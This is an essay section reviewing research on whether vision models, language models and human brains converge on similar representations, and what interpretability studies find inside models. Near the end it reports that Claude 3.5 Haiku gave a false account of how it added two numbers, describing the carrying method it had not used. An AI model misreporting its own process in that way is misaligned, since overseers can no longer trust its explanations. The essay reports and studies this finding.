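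They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. They found little evidence that networks converge on the overall geometry. Their hypothesis is weaker than the original, because networks with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but networks can have the same neighbours without having the same geometry.

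### Coarse and fine agreement

Even the agreement about neighbours may be rough. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions. For one vision model and one language model, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger set, the car's nearest neighbour might be a car at the same angle for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

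Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the number of neighbours grew with the set, to 1% of all inputs. So vision and language models represent broad categories similarly, but not fine distinctions.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continued in newer language models. The trend partly held when they measured a model's ability by text prediction or common-sense questions. When they used tests of reasoning and knowledge instead, newer models scored higher but did not become more like the vision model.

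A further test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories, with captions of up to 500 words. Within a category, the similarities between captions were almost the same in six language models from different families, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. Over the whole set, agreement between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% as high as agreement between vision models. Lengthening the captions beyond about 250 words didn't increase it, which suggests that missing detail wasn't the main reason it was low.

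### The dispute about distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. To separate the two, the paper used a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the least total length. In the four-item example, both models' trees link the cat to the dog and the car to the bus. Model A's third link joins the dog and the car, while model B's joins the cat and the bus, so the trees share two of their three links.

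For all of the same 204 pairs of models, the trees agreed more than expected by chance after calibration, and agreement generally rose with model size. You et al. then gave less credit for a shared link if its length differed between the two trees. With a mild penalty, the trees kept 83% of their original score. They kept 5.5% with a penalty so strict that lengths had to match to within about 1% to get much credit. Nearest-neighbour scores fell at almost the same rate. Penalising differences in length also flattened the trend with model size. This is better evidence than the lower scores that distances converge less than relations do, because any stricter test lowers scores.

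Shi, Han and colleagues doubt that the trees add much to the local measure (*From Plato to Aristotle*, October 2026). A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so it partly repeats that measure. These nearest-neighbour links account for both shared links in the four-item example and about 88% of the shared links in 136 pairs of real models. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grew with model size.

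They object mainly to the calibration, because the threshold depends on whichever layers would score highest by chance, and these may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small language model has a best CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.33. A larger model has a higher best CKA of 0.50, but another of its layers spreads its activity over so many dimensions that the threshold rises to 0.30, and its calibrated score is only 0.29.

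Shi and colleagues found that the threshold behaves this way in four families of language models. The table gives the correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia it grew more slowly, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family.

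This is a good reason to doubt that global convergence has disappeared, but it doesn't show that global convergence exists. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on only three model sizes. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best pair also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. The trends can also depend on how researchers prepare the data, even for nearest neighbours, where Gröger and colleagues consider convergence robust. Huh and colleagues had capped extreme activations before comparing models. Without this step, the BLOOMZ trend in the middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours.

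Shi and colleagues also argue that the drop in score that Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer together. In their tests, each doubling of the set cut the score between vision and language models by about a third, but cut the score between copies of one Pythia model trained from different random starts by less than 1%. This fits the view that vision and language models agree only coarsely, while copies of one model also agree on the details.

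### What makes networks agree

Some of the same experiments test whether only a few solutions work well. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress their inputs and reconstruct them. Many different internal arrangements work equally well for this. With no further constraint, none of 500 pairs of networks agreed closely on neighbours or distances, even with unlimited data. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 training examples. In this case, agreement depended on weight decay as well as on the data and the objective.

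Larger networks may be less sensitive. All 96 pairs of image classifiers trained without weight decay on 250,000 images agreed on neighbours to within the chosen tolerance, although Shi and colleagues had predicted they wouldn't.

A comparison of two kinds of contrastive learner in another simple model shows that the training objective matters too. With about 17 billion examples, both learners in 94 of 96 pairs ranked the distances among eight test inputs in exactly the same order. But the distances themselves stayed different, however much data the learners had.

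In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose that networks represent each thing roughly as a sum of its attributes. This would explain why networks might agree on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them. A kettle and a teapot would be close together in any network that represents both as having spouts and holding hot water, but how close would depend on the weight the network gives each attribute, which can vary with its design and training. As evidence, they broke networks' activity down into small sets of active features and found that these often matched better between vision and language models than the original activity did.

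They also found that language models and text-embedding models (networks that turn a text into a list of numbers for comparison) agreed more about common words than rare ones. The disagreement fits random error that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer has about ten times the error. If the same holds beyond single words, networks will agree least where data are scarce, which probably includes the unfamiliar tasks that worried Bensinger.

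### From networks to people

Language models agree with one another much more than with vision models, but they also share much of their training text, the transformer design, next-token prediction and many details of training. The comparisons don't show which of these causes the agreement. A brain has a different design and training history, so it may lack whatever makes the networks agree. Even the agreement between vision and language models may come partly from people, who chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. That would give some support to the version of P1 in which people and models learn from the same human record, but it wouldn't show that every capable learner ends up with the same representations.

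Of the four senses of "human-like", these measures test geometry. Mutual nearest neighbours tests a weak form of it, and RSA and CKA test stronger forms. If two systems had exactly the same geometry, an observer could also recover the same information from both, but a neighbour score of 0.16 is far too low to guarantee that. The measures don't test behaviour, because none of them uses a system's outputs. They also can't establish that two systems use the same algorithm, as the rewritten table of sums showed.

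Comparing networks with each other also can't show how similar they are to a brain, because human representations could differ from those of every large network even if those networks all had the same ones. Apart from the work on colour words, the experiments described here compare networks only with other networks. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work that found similarities between networks and brains, but *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that they mention it only briefly, as additional support. That paper treats similarity to the brain as a prediction that needs its own test. The prediction is that if larger and better models approach a representation that brains share, they should also match recorded brain activity more closely.

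## Do language models match activity in the human brain?

To test whether language models match the brain more closely as they improve, researchers give people and models the same text and compare the people's brain activity with the models' internal representations. Most calculate a brain score, which is the correlation between recorded brain activity and the activity predicted from a model's representations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviewed 25 recent studies, 22 of which used this method.

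### How researchers make a brain score

One widely used set of recordings comes from a 2018 study by Francisco Pereira and colleagues. In one experiment, six people read 243 sentences on 24 topics in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen and produced one brain image for each sentence. Each image is made up of voxels, and each voxel represents a block of tissue a few millimetres across that contains a huge number of neurons.

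Researchers usually keep only the voxels in the language network, a group of regions mostly in the left side of the brain that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words.

The researchers then run the same sentences through a language model and save the activations from one layer. For the smallest GPT-2, these are 768 numbers per sentence. For each voxel, they find the 768 weights that bring the weighted sum of these numbers closest to the voxel's activity.

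With 768 weights and only 243 sentences, ordinary regression could fit the recordings perfectly even if the model had nothing in common with the brain. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which minimises

sum of (recorded activity − predicted activity)² + α × sum of weights²,

where a larger α favours smaller weights. Suppose there is only one activation, with values of −1, 0 and 1 for three sentences, and the voxel's activity is −2, 0 and 2. Without a penalty, the best weight is 2 and the fit is perfect. With α at 2, the best weight is 1. When there are hundreds of activations, this shrinkage keeps the regression from relying on accidental patterns.

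A good fit still proves little, so the researchers test the weights on sentences they left out of the regression. If the predictions for three of these sentences are 1, 2 and 3, and the recorded activity is 1, 3 and 2, the correlation is 0.5. They repeat this with different sentences left out and average the correlations over voxels, usually for every layer.

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation well below 1 with them. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation a model could reach, called the noise ceiling, often from how well other people's brain activity predicts one person's. They then divide the model's raw correlation by this ceiling. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used a ceiling of 0.32, and the best of 19 models scored 0.65 after this division. Its raw correlation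 was therefore about 0.21, so it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the voxels' activity.

### What a high score can show

A high brain score shows that a model's activations contain some of the information in the voxels, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It is weaker evidence that the model and the brain have similar representational geometry, meaning similar distances between their representations, because the regression can give a large weight to a feature that hardly affects those distances in the model. It also can't establish that the model and the brain use the same algorithm.

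Suppose we try to use the cells of the table machine to predict the carry cell of the adding machine that carries. The original table has a separate cell for every sum, so the weights learned from some sums are useless for the others, and we can tell the machines apart by testing on held-out sums. But with the rewritten table, the machine looks up all seven digits that the carrying machine ends up with, including the carry, so it would get a perfect score without doing any carrying.

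Researchers can make the test harder by using a model to design new experiments. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used GPT-2 to find sentences that should strongly activate or suppress the language network. When new participants read the sentences, their brains responded largely as predicted. This makes it less likely that the match was an accident of one set of sentences, but a model can predict the brain's responses without working the same way the brain does.

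### The early results

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, scored highest. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reports that it accounted for 100% of the explainable variation in one of the three sets. Researchers took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimised to predict the next word. In 2022 Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King reported that a model's similarity to the brain depended mainly on how well it predicted words from their context, and that the middle layers matched best.

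Schrimpf and colleagues also found that untrained networks, whose weights are random, scored surprisingly well. This weakens the support that the earlier results seemed to give P2, the premise that people and models have similar objectives. Cannell's premises are about how systems learn, and an untrained network hasn't learned anything, so the part of a brain score that it can reach is not evidence for his argument.

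### Does the match improve with training and size?

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, followed eight sizes of Pythia through training, using 34 saved copies of each. Larger models have more activations, which gives the regression more inputs. To remove this advantage, the researchers used only the 128 activations in each model that responded most selectively to language. They tested the models on stories or topics that they had not used to fit the regression.

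Untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones on matching brain activity. During training, the scores rose quickly, peaked after about 2 to 8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, and then levelled off or declined. Grammar test results levelled off around the same point, while world knowledge and reasoning kept improving. Once the models predicted text better than people do, further improvement in prediction no longer came with a better match to the brain. Model size didn't reliably predict the match either.

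Pythia's fit to reading times peaked at about the same stage, so both kinds of evidence suggest that training on next-token prediction makes a model more like a human reader only up to a point.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, found that scores rose with training in every language region they examined. This may not conflict with the early peak, because 10 of their 19 saved copies came from roughly the first billion tokens. They also found that layers matched the brain better when their representations changed direction less sharply from one token to the next. In the largest model, with a billion weights, this held in most regions even after the researchers controlled for the stage of training, but they found little evidence of it in the two smallest models.

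*Brain-Language Model Alignment* describes several studies in which larger models matched the brain better. In one, Richard Antonello and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in model size raised scores by about the same amount. But when Lin and colleagues compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* concludes that the evidence supports the prediction that larger and more capable models match brains better. That seems too generous, since the trend is weakest in the studies that control for the number of activations.

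The review also covers work by Hosseini and colleagues, who found that models trained on 100 million words matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. This helps Cannell's case because children hear about 100 million words. Language models usually train on far more, but that difference may not matter much for this kind of similarity.

Other studies in the review suggest that factors besides better prediction also improve the match. Khai Loong Aw and Mariya Toneva trained models to summarise stories, which made them match the brain better without making them better at predicting text. The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. One study of 25 models found that it improved the match by 6% on average, while another, comparing models of the same size, found no significant benefit.

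### Simpler explanations

Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, focusing on the sentences from Pereira's study. They found a serious problem with how earlier researchers had chosen the held-out sentences.

Brain activity drifts slowly, so sentences read one after another tend to produce similar activity whatever they mean. Suppose a voxel's activity is about 5 throughout one passage and about 2 throughout the next. If a regression is fitted on three sentences from the first passage and tested on the fourth, it can predict 5 for the fourth just from which passage it belongs to. Earlier studies allowed this because they shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets.

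To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that recorded only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were near it. These features contained no words, but they predicted brain activity better than the largest GPT-2 did. They accounted for 81.5% of the variation that GPT-2 explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. When the researchers kept each passage together, the ranking of GPT-2's layers nearly reversed, and the middle layers did best instead of the early and late layers, which had done best with shuffled sentences.

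The researchers then found that, on these sentences, sentence length and position in the passage fully explained why untrained networks score well. An untrained GPT-2 contains information about both. Some of its activations are positive on average, so their sum over a sentence tends to be larger for longer sentences. It also adds a fixed list of random numbers at each position in the text, so sentences at the same point in different passages have similar activations. Adding the untrained network to a regression that already used length and position did not improve its predictions.

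AlKhamissi and colleagues instead suggest that untrained networks do well because they combine information from several tokens. Networks that did this, even by simple averaging, matched the brain better than networks that used only the last token. Both explanations could be partly right, but neither requires the transformer's design to be especially brain-like, since averaging isn't specific to transformers or brains.

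Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length, sentence position and a fixed list of numbers for each word explained most of trained GPT-2's score for predicting brain activity. Word sense and sentence structure explained a little more. The lists of numbers put words with similar meanings close together, so GPT-2 and the brain probably share information about what words mean. But a dictionary of such lists could supply most of that information without the calculations in GPT-2's later layers.

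In 2025 the same group, led by Nima Hadidi, extended the criticism, arguing that some apparent similarities between models and brains come from fragile methods and overlooked confounds. Liu and colleagues cite this work as a reason to ask whether a high score shows a deep similarity or only a shared sensitivity to simple statistics.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested whether the match depends on the language. Transformers predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, so the match is not limited to English. The study also compared how brain scores and surprisal vary across layers, to test whether prediction explains the match. The two patterns differed, and a measure of how far each layer compresses its information did not reproduce the brain-score pattern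 either. The match therefore looks more robust than critics might have expected, but less informative about how models and brains process language.

### A test that no model passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposed a much stricter test called L-PACT. To pass, a comparison must meet four main requirements:

- The model must predict held-out brain activity better than simple features do, and better than random or scrambled versions of the model's own features.
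- The model's pattern of similarity to different places in the brain must resemble the pattern among those places.
- Removing one kind of information from the model, such as surprisal, must harm the predictions it should harm more than it harms others.
- The match must come close enough to the match between one brain recording and another.

Jia applied the test to existing recordings from people hearing natural speech. All 146 final comparisons failed because the control features explained the apparent match. Looser standards would have given many positive results. For example, 1,224 of 2,304 comparisons of similarity patterns were positive before Jia accounted for the controls.

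A comparison must also meet all the requirements at once, and Jia adds that it must hold up across repeated recordings. Even a model with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of five requirements would meet all five only 33% of the time. But the difficulty of meeting them all together can't explain the result here, because no comparison met even one of the four main requirements.

The individual requirements are also strict. The model has to beat the best of at least eight controls, so if the model and the controls were equally good and differed only by noise, the model would come first at most one time in nine. Some controls, such as the model's features with the token order shuffled, keep much of the real information. Jia acknowledges that controls like these can capture genuine similarities in how models and brains represent language.

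To check that the test could detect a real match, Jia gave it an artificial signal, which passed. In a dataset called Brain Treebank, brain activity from one recording session also passed on all nine measures when compared with activity from another session. But when Jia compared different people listening to a podcast, their brain activity passed on none of the nine, so even another human brain would not have counted as human-like on those recordings.

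Only 35 of 414 comparisons showed a positive correlation between predicted and recorded activity before any controls, which is also odd because other studies usually find one. Perhaps the recordings or the features were too poor for a match to show up. Of the 146 final comparisons, 134 used one set of magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. The six models were small, with at most about 1.7 billion weights.

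L-PACT is one person's reanalysis of other groups' recordings, and Jia doesn't claim that language models and brains are unrelated. The result is a good reason to distrust a brain score reported without controls, but weak evidence that the models don't match brain activity.

### English stories or computer code?

Researchers can also test what a brain score measures by changing a model's training and seeing whether the score changes. Parra's 2025 study included three networks trained on proteins instead of text, and their match to the brain disappeared. But a network built to process amino acid sequences probably can't process English well, so the comparison is not very fair.

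Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, ran a better-controlled experiment with 25 networks built like the smallest GPT-2. Five learned to predict simple English stories, and each of the rest learned to predict one of four kinds of computer code, from Python down to the machine code that a processor runs. All 25 used the same vocabulary of tokens. Parra compared them with three networks with random weights.

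The table gives the raw correlation averaged over all 12 layers. The rows can't be compared because some recordings are noisier than others.

| Recordings | Random weights | Code | English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, fMRI, 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute, fMRI, 1,000 sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank, fMRI, spoken stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko, electrodes on the brain | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

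Models trained on English scored higher than models trained on code, by 0.053 on Pereira's sentences and 0.059 on Tuckute's. The other two sets showed no reliable difference. Models trained on code scored close to networks with random weights on all four sets. Models trained on English also scored higher than the random networks on the first two sets, but with only three random networks, that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for 12 tests.

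Tuckute's sentences all have six words, and participants read them in isolation, so the number of words and the position in a passage can't explain the English networks' higher score. The random networks still reached 84% of that score, so most of the raw score didn't depend on what a network had learned.

Parra also compared the networks with the brain using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which involves no fitted regression. On Pereira's sentences, the English networks reached a correlation of 0.14, and no code network exceeded 0.07. This is some evidence of similar geometry, though 0.14 is low and the English networks' advantage did not appear in every set of recordings.

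Separately trained networks can have similar activity without resembling a brain. The networks trained on machine code had a CKA similarity score of 0.86 with one another, close to the 0.90 for the English networks. But their activity varied mainly in about three dimensions, and they matched the brain no better than random networks did.

Parra also replaced every noun, verb, adjective and similar word in the training stories with a made-up word. Networks trained on these stories scored 0.115 on Pereira's sentences, compared with 0.107 for networks trained on the originals. Shuffling the word order, or swapping words for others of the same type, made no detectable difference either, although doing both gave the lowest score. Each condition had only three networks, so the experiment could have missed small effects. But if the training stories can lose so much of their meaning without lowering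 a network's brain score, the score probably doesn't measure much of what a reader understands.

All 25 networks were trained on next-token prediction, so the results show that sharing this objective is not enough to produce a match with the brain. The training data also matter, which supports Cannell's view that they shape a network's internal representations and makes P1 more important to his argument. The results don't show that P1 is true, however. People in these experiments were reading English, and a network that has learned English represents more of what matters in an English sentence than one that has learned only code. The number of passes through the training data also varied, from about a third of a pass for the assembly code to almost seven for the Python.

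### Prediction or feedback?

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, varied the objective instead. They taught 102 adults a 13-word artificial language that described moves in a board game. Participants heard phrases and sentences, judged whether each was grammatical, and were told whether they were right. The training lasted seven days, and the researchers recorded participants' brain activity with fMRI on the first day.

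The researchers also trained small two-layer networks on the same language. One learned to predict the next token, another learned from the correct answers to the grammar questions, a third learned both tasks, and a fourth learned to judge grammar from rewards. The researchers used RSA to compare each network's geometry with the brain's, controlling for sentence length and for what an untrained network could explain.

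Although the participants were learning from feedback, the prediction network explained the largest share of the brain activity that no other network explained. It also matched brain activity better than the others in 8 of 12 brain networks. The two networks that judged grammar matched less well, despite their high accuracy. The one trained on correct answers reached 100% accuracy, but its match varied a lot between training runs. The one trained on rewards averaged 96% over ten runs, but its representations showed no significant match.

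This is among the better evidence for P2, because the networks had the same basic design and learned the same language. It also suggests that the training objective strongly affects what a network represents. In the hidden layers, the geometry of the prediction network correlated at only about 0.08 with that of the network trained on correct answers.

But the comparison doesn't completely isolate the objective, because the prediction network saw only grammatical sentences, while the grammar judges also saw ungrammatical ones. The researchers trained another prediction network on as many sentences as the grammar judges saw, all grammatical, and found the same match. That makes the amount of data an unlikely explanation, but the ungrammatical sentences remain a possible one.

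The prediction network may also match better because it has to keep more information. A network that only judges grammar can discard whatever doesn't affect its yes-or-no answer, such as which game piece moved. A network that predicts every word must keep more of the sentence, as must a person who hears the sentence while watching the move. This is a version of Antonello and Huth's objection that prediction produces features useful for many purposes, so a match doesn't show that the brain learns by prediction.

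Feedback mattered more for predicting differences between learners. Yang and colleagues tried to predict how well each participant would judge new sentences on the seventh day. Predictions based only on early answers had a correlation of 0.27 with actual results. Adding brain activity related to the network trained on correct answers raised the correlation to 0.43. Adding activity related to the prediction network gave no significant improvement.

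So the experiment supports the weaker version of P2, that prediction is one of several signals people learn from. The reward-trained network learned from rewards alone, starting from random weights, while today's assistants are pretrained first, so its failure doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes assistants less brain-like. The participants were also adults who already spoke Mandarin and had studied English, so the results may not apply to how children learn their first language.

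### What the language network leaves out

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) argues that there must be at least some correspondence between models' representations and the language network's responses, because the former can predict the latter for many different sentences, but it does not claim a one-to-one match. This seems about right, even after the criticisms, since sentence length or slow drift alone can't easily explain the advantage of English over code in two sets of recordings. Models and the language network probably share some information, mostly about words and to a smaller extent about sentence structure. There is also some weaker evidence that their representations have similar geometry.

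But the language network is only a small part of what people use to think. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) explains that it does not respond when people do non-verbal tasks that involve numbers, understanding actions or working out what others believe. People with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after brain damage, can often still do these things. Xie and Alanwar, who call language models the best current models of the human language network, also point out that arithmetic, algebra and reasoning about other minds can survive the loss of language.

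Models predict some activity outside the language network. The study of Mandarin, English and French found this in regions that combine information from several senses and in structures below the cortex. But people listening to a story also picture it, remember similar events and react to what happens, so activity in many parts of the brain will follow the story. A model that represents the story can therefore predict some of that activity without doing what those parts do.

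This limits how much we can learn from brain scores about the plans that worried Bensinger, because people rely heavily on regions outside the language network when they plan. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that models' reasoning kept improving long after their match with the language network had leveled off. We can't determine from recordings of people reading sentences whether the models learned to reason as people do or in some quite different way, because those people weren't solving problems or making plans.

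## What has been found inside language models?

The critic in the 2023 exchange wanted researchers to examine the representations directly. Brain recordings are too coarse for that, but in a language model researchers can read every activation, change any of them and rerun the network. They can test the model the way one would test the adding machines, by changing the carry and checking whether the answer changes.

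These experiments can show whether a network has an internal model of its subject or only a collection of word patterns. They can also show whether that model is like a person's, which is a separate question. For example, a weather service's computer models the atmosphere in detail by dividing it into millions of boxes of air, but no human forecaster thinks that way. Cannell and his critic disagreed about whether the internal models are human-like, so finding one in a network doesn't settle their dispute.

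### Beliefs about a hidden process

Internal models are easiest to check for when researchers have invented the world the network learns about. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. One process they use as an illustration outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats these steps forever.

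Suppose an observer knows this rule but starts reading at an unknown point, so each step has a 1/3 chance of coming next. The observer then sees a 1. The second step always prints 1 and the random step does so half the time, so by Bayes' rule the 1 came from the second step with probability 2/3 and from the random step with probability 1/3. The observer therefore assigns probability 2/3 to a random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0.

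| Tokens seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could in principle ignore this difference until it affected the next prediction. But Shai and colleagues expected transformers to represent the difference straight away.

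Each row's three beliefs add up to one, so they fix a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. In another process, with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C, the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in a network's last layer to the three probabilities, and the mapped activations formed the same fractal. It still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which beliefs went with which inputs, it collapsed to a point, so the fitting alone had not produced the fractal.

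A third process prints two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. There are 36 possible beliefs about its state, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between these beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. The full pattern was missing from the last layer but appeared when the researchers combined all the layers.

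Next-token prediction can therefore give a network an internal model that covers more than the next token. These networks resemble an ideal Bayesian in the information they represent and in its geometry, which is good evidence for P3 in small networks. But few people who watched a stream of As, Bs and Cs would form anything like a fractal of beliefs. The distinctions these networks represent are useful to any accurate predictor, including a Solomonoff inductor, so finding them in a network isn't evidence that it is more human-like.

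### Board games and planets

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board. The researchers could still work out from its activations which squares held black or white discs. When they altered the activations as if a disc had changed colour, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so it was using this information to make its predictions.

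A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that they could read the board using a simple weighted sum of the network's activations. This worked when they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The network has the same information as a person looking at the board, arranged slightly differently. In 2024 Adam Karvonen found a similar board in a network trained on chess, along with an estimate of the players' skill.

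Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks rely on such a board when they learn something new. They labelled every Othello board 0 or 1 at random, trained a network on a few labelled games and checked its answers on others. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that have reached the same one.

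A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike, while one without pretraining scored 0.71. Pretraining improved this score for four other network designs, but it made all five designs worse at telling different boards apart. The pretrained networks were especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. A network trained to reconstruct the board often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

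This finding is compatible with the results of Shai and colleagues, although their networks distinguished beliefs that led to the same next-token prediction. A network can contain information that it makes little use of in a new task, and Shai and colleagues found that some distinctions had disappeared by the last layer.

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment is about planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law is

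F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which the distance makes no difference at all. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

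The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass. The network's input positions were rounded to about 0.014 of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 of that distance, so the network probably couldn't infer the masses of most planets. That would explain why it got the size of the forces wrong, but not why its formulas changed from sample to sample or left out distance.

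The network evidently learned to predict orbits without learning one law that it could apply to new tasks, much like the fractured representations in the network that drew a skull. People don't always know the underlying law either. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits well without knowing Newton's law, and in 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues found that many university students wrongly expected a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving. The orbit experiment is evidence that good predictions don't guarantee a good internal model, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model is human-like. The network also learned only from coordinates, while a language model can learn from physics textbooks.

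### How a model adds two numbers

Addition is a better test of whether a model works as people do, because most people learn the same method at school. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found that some paths estimate the sum while another, working in parallel, finds its last digit. This second kind of path has features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and they promote answers ending in 5. Later layers combine the results. For example, if the estimate is between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

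When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method works, but the network had used a different one. Claude's training text contains many explanations of carrying, so it could learn to repeat them. People rarely write down how they add in their heads, so gradient descent had to find a method without such descriptions. One would expect this pattern if distillation mostly passes on what people put into words.

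Also in 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three other language models, which had been through pretraining only. They found that the models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, like the hands of clocks that go round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. For a clock with T steps, the representation of a number a includes

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

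To add two numbers, a network can add their angles, using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. On the ten-step clock, each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 ends at 216 degrees, which is the position for 6, and 59 ends at 324 degrees, the position for 9. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position for 5. On the hundred-step clock the same procedure gives 95. By changing the activations, Kantamneni and Tegmark confirmed that the models use these clocks, but they couldn't pin down the exact calculation that turns two numbers into their sum.

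The clocks and the paths in Claude can both find the last digit separately from the rough size of the answer, and neither method needs a cell that holds the carry.

Fast human arithmetic isn't very close to the school method either. Many people add 36 and 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, or by adding the tens first. They also seem to have separate ways of getting exact and approximate answers. In 1999 Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues taught Russian-English bilinguals sums in one of their languages. When tested in the other language, they were slower to give exact answers but no slower to choose approximate ones. Brain scans also showed different patterns of activity for exact and approximate addition.

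Broadly, Claude and an adult may both add by combining memorised facts about digits with a sense of size, but the details clearly differ. People tend to take longer when a sum involves a carry, while a network puts every sum through the same number of layers. I also know of no evidence that people add by rotating numbers around circles. Claude's false explanation is less of a difference than it seems, because people also give false explanations of what they did. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

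### A workspace for unspoken words

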